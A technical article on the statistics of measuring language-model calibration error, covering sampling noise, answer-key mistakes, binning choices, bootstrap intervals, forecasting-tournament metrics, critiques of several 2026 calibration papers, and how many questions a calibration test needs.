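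When a model is overconfident in nearly every bin, its calibration error is close to its mean confidence minus its accuracy, which has a standard error of about √(0.25/2,500), or 1 point. The difference between two models then has a standard error of about 1.4 points if their errors are independent, so it has to be nearly 3 points to be distinguishable from sampling noise. GPT-5.4 Pro's 9-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 is well above that threshold, the gap between Muse Spark and Gemini is below it, and the 3-point gap between Claude and Muse Spark is borderline, especially after rounding. A copy of *Humanity's Last Exam* with figures from February lists the same Gemini model at 50%, so a one-point change can appear without a new model.

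Mistakes in the answer key could matter more than sampling noise. According to the same entry, an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. If the key is wrong for 10% of all questions and a model gives the true answer to half of those, its measured accuracy is 5 points too low, and it looks 5 points more overconfident than it is. Adding more questions with the same rate of mistakes would not reduce this error.

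### Fifty answers to each question

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, tested five commercial models on HLE and two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and PopQA. They asked each question 50 times, averaged the stated confidences and calculated the ECE with 10 equal-width bins. If their software couldn't read a confidence, they counted it as 100%, which makes the models look more confident.

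The calibration errors ranged from 0.20 to 0.81. The noise floor is at most about 0.02 for the roughly 4,300 SimpleQA questions and 0.06 for the smallest sample, 499 PopQA questions, so sampling noise alone can't explain any model's error. Some models are too close to rank, however. On SimpleQA, xAI's model had an error of 0.606 and Mistral's 0.602, a difference of 0.004 with a standard error of about 0.009.

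Figures from separate studies can differ for reasons other than sampling noise. On HLE, this study reports a calibration error of 0.68 and an accuracy of 10% for GPT-5.4, while Scale AI's table lists a calibration error of 38% and an accuracy of 44% for GPT-5.4 Pro. The model versions, test conditions and formulas all differ.

Wang and colleagues also tried a score that doesn't rely on the model's self-reports, the share of the 50 answers that match the most common one. This score is too high on average because the most common answer in a sample is often overrepresented by chance. If a model has two equally likely answers, the more common one makes up about 56% of 50 draws on average. The researchers therefore also used half of the answers to identify the most common one and the other half to measure its share.

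The second method's ECE was 0.006 to 0.020 lower for all 15 combinations of model and question set. A bootstrap that compared the two methods on the same questions confirmed the improvement for 11 of the 15. Such small differences are detectable because both methods use the same right and wrong answers, so most of the outcome noise cancels.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments mostly rank entrants by accuracy and don't use a calibration error. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. In March 2026 it adopted the Brier Index as its main metric, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains. The index is (1 − √B) × 100, where B is a Brier score. Entrants may answer different questions, so ForecastBench first adjusts B for question difficulty, by a method set out in the Forecasting Research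 Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

*The copier line*, an independent analysis, calculates the superforecasters' index on prediction-market questions as 75.6, based on a Brier score of 0.0596. Its data cover 423,396 resolved forecasts by 572 entries, an average of about 740 each. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster had this Brier score on 740 independent questions, outcome noise alone could give the index a standard error of up to 1.6 points. The analysis calculates 95% intervals for the adjusted scores by resampling each entry's questions 2,000 times.

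The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. This doesn't show that they are equally well calibrated, because the Brier score also rewards resolution. Good Judgment adds that only a fraction of the questions have known outcomes, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Confidence intervals based on these questions may not apply to long-range forecasts.

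Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* covers a tournament from January to April 2026. The ten best bots scored between 13.2 and 18.9, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide on average. This implies a standard error of about 2.2 for each bot and, if their errors are independent, 3.1 for the difference between two. First and tenth place are less than two standard errors apart, and comparing the highest and lowest of ten scores makes a large gap more likely to arise by chance.

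### Which papers give intervals

Some recent papers give intervals for their other results but not for calibration. *DecisionPivot* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions inside larger systems, uses bootstrap intervals elsewhere but reports a 15-bin ECE as a single number and states that "its sampling uncertainty is not quantified".

*Correct Choices, Failed Sequences* (2026) recalculates a 10-bin ECE in each of 99,999 bootstrap samples, with 384 items in each subject area. Using that many samples makes the ends of the interval precise but doesn't remove the noise that resampling adds. For a perfectly calibrated model with scores near 0.8 and equally filled bins, the ECE averages 0.052 in the original samples of 384 items and 0.073 in bootstrap samples drawn from them.

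*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) uses 300 resamples of 1,065 questions from seven sets. An independent model agreed with 94% to 99% of the stored answers in each set. If the stored answers are wrong in most of the disagreements, these errors could matter as much as sampling noise when the calibration error is only a few points.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports a difference in ECE much larger than noise would explain. Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about the internal states of other models. The researchers derived confidence from repeated answers at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The ECE was 0.057 at the lower temperature, with an interval of 0.048 to 0.067, and 0.083 at the higher one, with an interval of 0.076 to 0.093.

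### Forty-seven questions

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, tested whether longer reasoning makes models overconfident. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 47 trick questions at four levels of reasoning, with three runs per level. The ECE (± standard deviation over the three runs) was 0.044 ± 0.015 with no reasoning and 0.050 ± 0.049 with medium reasoning. The difference of 0.006 has a standard error of about 0.03, and the paper also describes the two results as indistinguishable.

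The standard deviations also leave out part of the noise, because all three runs used the same 47 questions. They measure how much the model's answers vary between runs, but not how much the result would change with 47 different questions. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 45 answers a confidence of 0.9 each, its ECE would average 0.036 with a standard deviation of 0.027, so both reported errors would be unremarkable for such a model.

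More fundamentally, these ECEs are inconsistent with the paper's own figures for overconfidence. The paper reports that with no reasoning, the model's mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.49. If all predictions were in one bin, the ECE would equal that gap, and splitting the bin can't lower it, so an ECE of 0.044 is impossible on the same data. The same is true with the longest reasoning, where the ECE is 0.015 and the gap is 0.245. If the gaps are right, the model was badly overconfident at every reasoning length, though least so at the longest.

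Only 574 of the 1,368 responses were usable. Hiremath and Hiremath warn that a model may be more likely to give a readable confidence when it is sure of its answer, which would make the usable responses look too confident.

### Resampling 771 sentences

Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, measured the effect of sample size on ECE. They compared the probabilities that language models give to "he" and "she" with human judgements of which pronoun fits a stereotype. For one model, DeepSeek-8B, they drew subsets of five different sizes from a set of 771 sentences, with 100 subsets of each size, and calculated the ECE of every subset.

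| Sentences | Mean ECE | Standard deviation | Standard deviation for fresh sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.263 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| 150 | 0.243 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| 250 | 0.242 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| 500 | 0.240 | 0.008 | 0.013 |

The upward bias at 50 sentences is only about 0.02 because the true error is large. For a perfectly calibrated model with 10 equally filled bins and an outcome variance of 0.2, the ECE measured on 50 cases would average about 0.16.

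The third column understates the noise in large samples because Sabir and colleagues drew each subset without replacement, so any two subsets of 500 share most of their sentences. The last column divides the third by √((771 − n)/770), the usual correction for an average. The corrected values are roughly 0.28/√n, which suggests a standard error of about 0.010 for the full set of 771 sentences and a 95% interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.26.

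The researchers also recalibrated the models on 385 sentences and tested them on the other 386. The ECE fell to about a third of its earlier value, which for DeepSeek-8B would be about 0.08. The noise floor for 386 cases and 10 bins is up to about 0.06, so much of the remaining error could be noise.

### Is miscalibration undetectable when errors are rare?

Wang (2026) claims in *The Verification Tax* that no method can detect miscalibration when the expected number of wrong answers in the test is below about 1. That number is the number of labelled cases, m, times the model's error rate, ε.

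The argument compares two models that both give every answer a score of 1 − ε. The first is perfectly calibrated, and the second is wrong at a rate of ε + δ, so its calibration error is δ. Telling them apart takes a number of cases proportional to ε/δ². Wang then sets δ equal to ε, so the second model makes twice as many mistakes as its scores imply, and the required number of cases becomes proportional to 1/ε.

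Under these assumptions the argument is sound. Suppose both models assign 99% confidence to their answers, but the first is wrong 1% of the time and the second 2%. With 100 questions, we expect one mistake from the first and two from the second. A test that rejects calibration after four or more mistakes has a false-alarm rate of about 2% and detects the second model's miscalibration 14% of the time. With 1,000 questions, a test that rejects at 16 or more mistakes has a false-alarm rate just under 5% and detects it about 84% of the time. So power rises gradually and is still low when mε is 1, as it is with 100 questions.

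The general claim is false, though, because the calibration error can differ from the error rate. Suppose a model says 90% every time but is right 99.9% of the time. With 100 questions, mε is only 0.1, and the model will usually answer all of them correctly. If its true accuracy were 90%, the chance of 100 correct answers would be about 3 in 100,000, so the test easily detects the underconfidence.

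The claim is closer to the truth for overconfidence. A model's mean score can't exceed 1, so on average it can't be overconfident by more than its error rate. Only wrong answers can provide evidence of overconfidence, and when the expected number of them, mε, is 0.5, there is a 61% chance of seeing none.

Wang also concludes that better models are harder to audit. This is true if the calibration error we want to detect shrinks in proportion to the model's error rate. But detecting a fixed calibration error of, say, 2 points takes fewer cases with a more accurate model, because its outcomes vary less.

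The paper bases its claim about benchmark rankings on a second formula, (Lε/m)^(1/3), where L limits how fast the calibration error can change with the score. Wang treats differences between models as noise if they are smaller than this value. The value is a worst-case rate with its unknown constant set to 1, and it allows for errors hidden inside bins as well as sampling noise. One of the paper's proofs of the rate also fails, because the calibration curves it compares all have the same calibration error, so an estimator that always gave that number would be right for all of them.

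On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, the formula gives 0.025 to 0.034 for the three models tested. Llama-3.1-405B had an ECE of 0.118 (bootstrap interval 0.113 to 0.124) and Qwen3-Next-80B had an ECE of 0.143 (0.137 to 0.149). The difference is more than five standard errors, although it would count as a tie under the formula.

The paper reports that 65% of MMLU's 57 subjects give no usable ranking of the three models, and that 77% of the comparisons between pairs are noise. Both figures come from comparing differences in accuracy with a threshold meant for calibration, which is much higher than the one for accuracy. In high-school macroeconomics, with 390 questions, two of the models scored about 89% and 78%. The paper counts this difference as noise, although it is about four standard errors. The paper also applies a threshold for accuracy to 64 comparisons of published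 scores, and finds 23% of them unverifiable or marginal.

Some of the data also look faulty. The paper reports a 100% error rate for Llama-4-Maverick on 701 questions from WinoGrande, but each question has only two options, so guessing would get about half of them right. The result is more likely to come from a mistake in reading the answers than from a model that is always wrong.

### Round numbers, related questions and repeated runs

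Language models asked for a percentage tend to give a few round numbers, such as 80, 90 or 95. In one result from *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, the stated confidences formed a single point at the top of the scale, with an ECE of 0.783. Repeated scores make calibration easier to measure, but they can fall on the boundaries of the usual bins. With 10 equal-width bins, a confidence of 90% is exactly on a boundary, and which bin it goes in depends on the software.

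Bins with equal numbers of answers have to split up answers with identical confidence. If a model gave all 2,500 HLE questions the same confidence, the natural choice would be one bin, with a noise floor of at most 1 point. Bins of 100 answers would raise it to as much as 5 points. If the answers are stored by subject, the bins may also separate subjects. Suppose a model always says 50% and is right 60% of the time in one half of the subjects and 40% in the other. It is perfectly calibrated overall, but bins split by subject would show an error of 10 points.

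A stated confidence may not be the model's probability for its answer. Sun and colleagues note that a model sometimes reports almost no confidence in its choice among four options, although its most likely answer should have a probability of at least 25%.

Questions about the same document or event often have correlated outcomes. If each group has k questions and the gaps y − s within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the average gap is multiplied by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so 1,000 questions give about as much precision as 450 independent ones. *DecisionPivot* accounts for this in its accuracy results by resampling whole groups.

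The same problem arises when researchers ask one question in several wordings. Asking 500 questions in five wordings each produces 2,500 rows of data from only 500 questions. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, resamples whole questions when it fits its scoring curve. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), which studies the effect of wording, resamples 25 summary values for one of its calibration results. If those values share questions, the resulting confidence interval leaves out the noise they have in common.

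Repeated runs reduce only the noise in the model's answers. In Miller's example, that noise contributes 1/6 to the variance and the choice of questions contributes 1/12. With ten answers to each question, the total variance falls from 0.25 to 1/12 + 1/60 = 0.10. A thousand questions asked ten times each are then as informative as 2,500 asked once, and no number of repetitions could raise that figure above 3,000.

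Repetition also complicates the null hypothesis of perfect calibration, which fixes the variance at s(1 − s) only for single answers. For averages of repeated answers, the variance also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty, which we have to estimate from the data.

### Probabilities in place of outcomes

Sometimes each case has a probability instead of, or in addition to, a 0 or a 1. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) replaces the observed frequency in each bin with the average of those probabilities and keeps the rest of the ECE formula the same.

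Using true probabilities as labels instead of yes-or-no outcomes removes a lot of noise. In the earlier example, where cases with a score of 0.7 have true probabilities of 0.5 or 0.9, the outcomes have a variance of 0.21 but the true probabilities only 0.04. The average label is 0.7 either way, but with true probabilities it takes about a fifth as many cases to measure it to a given precision. True probabilities are available in simulations and games of chance. Repeating the same trial many times can also approximate them, but this isn't possible for an election or tomorrow's weather.

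If the labels are somebody's opinions, the result measures agreement with that person. Leznik gives the example of a radiologist who is 70% confident that a tumour is malignant. A model that copies the radiologist's probabilities exactly has an error of zero, even if only half of the tumours given 70% are malignant. Such labels can replace outcomes in a calibration check only if their average matches the true frequency at every score.

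Leznik also argues that overconfident models get better ordinary ECE values. For events with a probability of 51%, the gap between score and outcome in a single case averages 0.500 for a score of 0.51 and 0.490 for a score of 0.99. But in a bin with many cases, the gap between the average score and the average outcome approaches 0 for a score of 0.51 and 0.48 for a score of 0.99.

In one of the paper's experiments, a model that gives exactly the right probabilities has an ECE of about 0.115 at every sample size from 500 to 10,000. This error comes from the labels, not from sampling noise. Each label is set to 1 whenever the true probability is at least one half, so an event with a probability of 70% counts as a success every time. If outcomes were drawn at random from the probabilities, the ECE would fall towards zero as the sample grew.

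Majority votes create the same problem. Sabir and colleagues used them to turn several people's judgements of each sentence into a 0 or a 1. If 70% of people would choose "he" for a certain kind of sentence, a large panel's majority would choose it almost every time, and a model that gave "he" a 70% probability would look underconfident by about 30 points. Using the share of votes instead of a 0 or a 1 would avoid this, and the result would measure how closely the model matches people's opinions.

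### How many questions to ask

Suppose we want an 80% chance of detecting a calibration error of 0.05, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The number of questions we need depends on the kind of error we expect.

In the simplest case, all the scores are near 0.8 and the true frequency is 0.75. We can then test the total number of right answers, which takes

n = [(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) / 0.05]²

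or about 528 independent questions. The number 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.84 the power. With scores near 0.5 the same formula gives about 783, and with scores near 0.9 about 316.

| Aim | Method | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect scores that are all 5 points too high | Total number right | 528 |
| Detect scores that are all 5 points too high | ECE with 15 equally filled bins | About 1,060 |
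| Detect 5-point errors that alternate over ten known bands | Squared gaps in ten matching bins | About 1,040 |
| Detect 5-point errors that alternate over ten known bands | Range of the cumulative sum | About 20,000 |
| Show that the average gap is below 5 points | 95% confidence interval | 673 |

The first two rows and the last assume scores near 0.8, and the other two assume an outcome variance of 0.16. The alternating errors alone would need about 40,000 questions to push the cumulative range past its threshold, but noise usually widens the range enough for 20,000 to suffice. In the last row, a perfectly calibrated model has an 80% chance of an interval that lies entirely within 5 points of zero. Such an interval rules out a large average gap but not errors that cancel.

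If a model states ten different confidences and we test each one separately, we need a stricter threshold to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. With that threshold, testing a confidence of 0.8 takes about 885 questions answered at that confidence. To detect a 5-point difference in overconfidence between two models with confidences near 0.8, we need about 1,000 questions per model, or fewer if both answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong.

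For a realistic test, suppose we expect scores near 0.8 that are all too high, so we start with 528 questions. If they come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, we multiply by 2.2 to get 1,162. If we expect one answer in ten to be unusable, we need 1,162/0.9, or about 1,300 questions in 260 groups. The extra questions make up for the number of answers lost, but they don't remove any bias that arises if those answers differ from the rest.

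Before collecting the data, we can check the plan by simulation. We take scores from a small pilot, generate many sets of grouped outcomes with and without the 5-point error, and run the planned test on each set. If the test rejects the calibrated model more than 5% of the time, or detects the error less than 80% of the time, we change the test or add questions.
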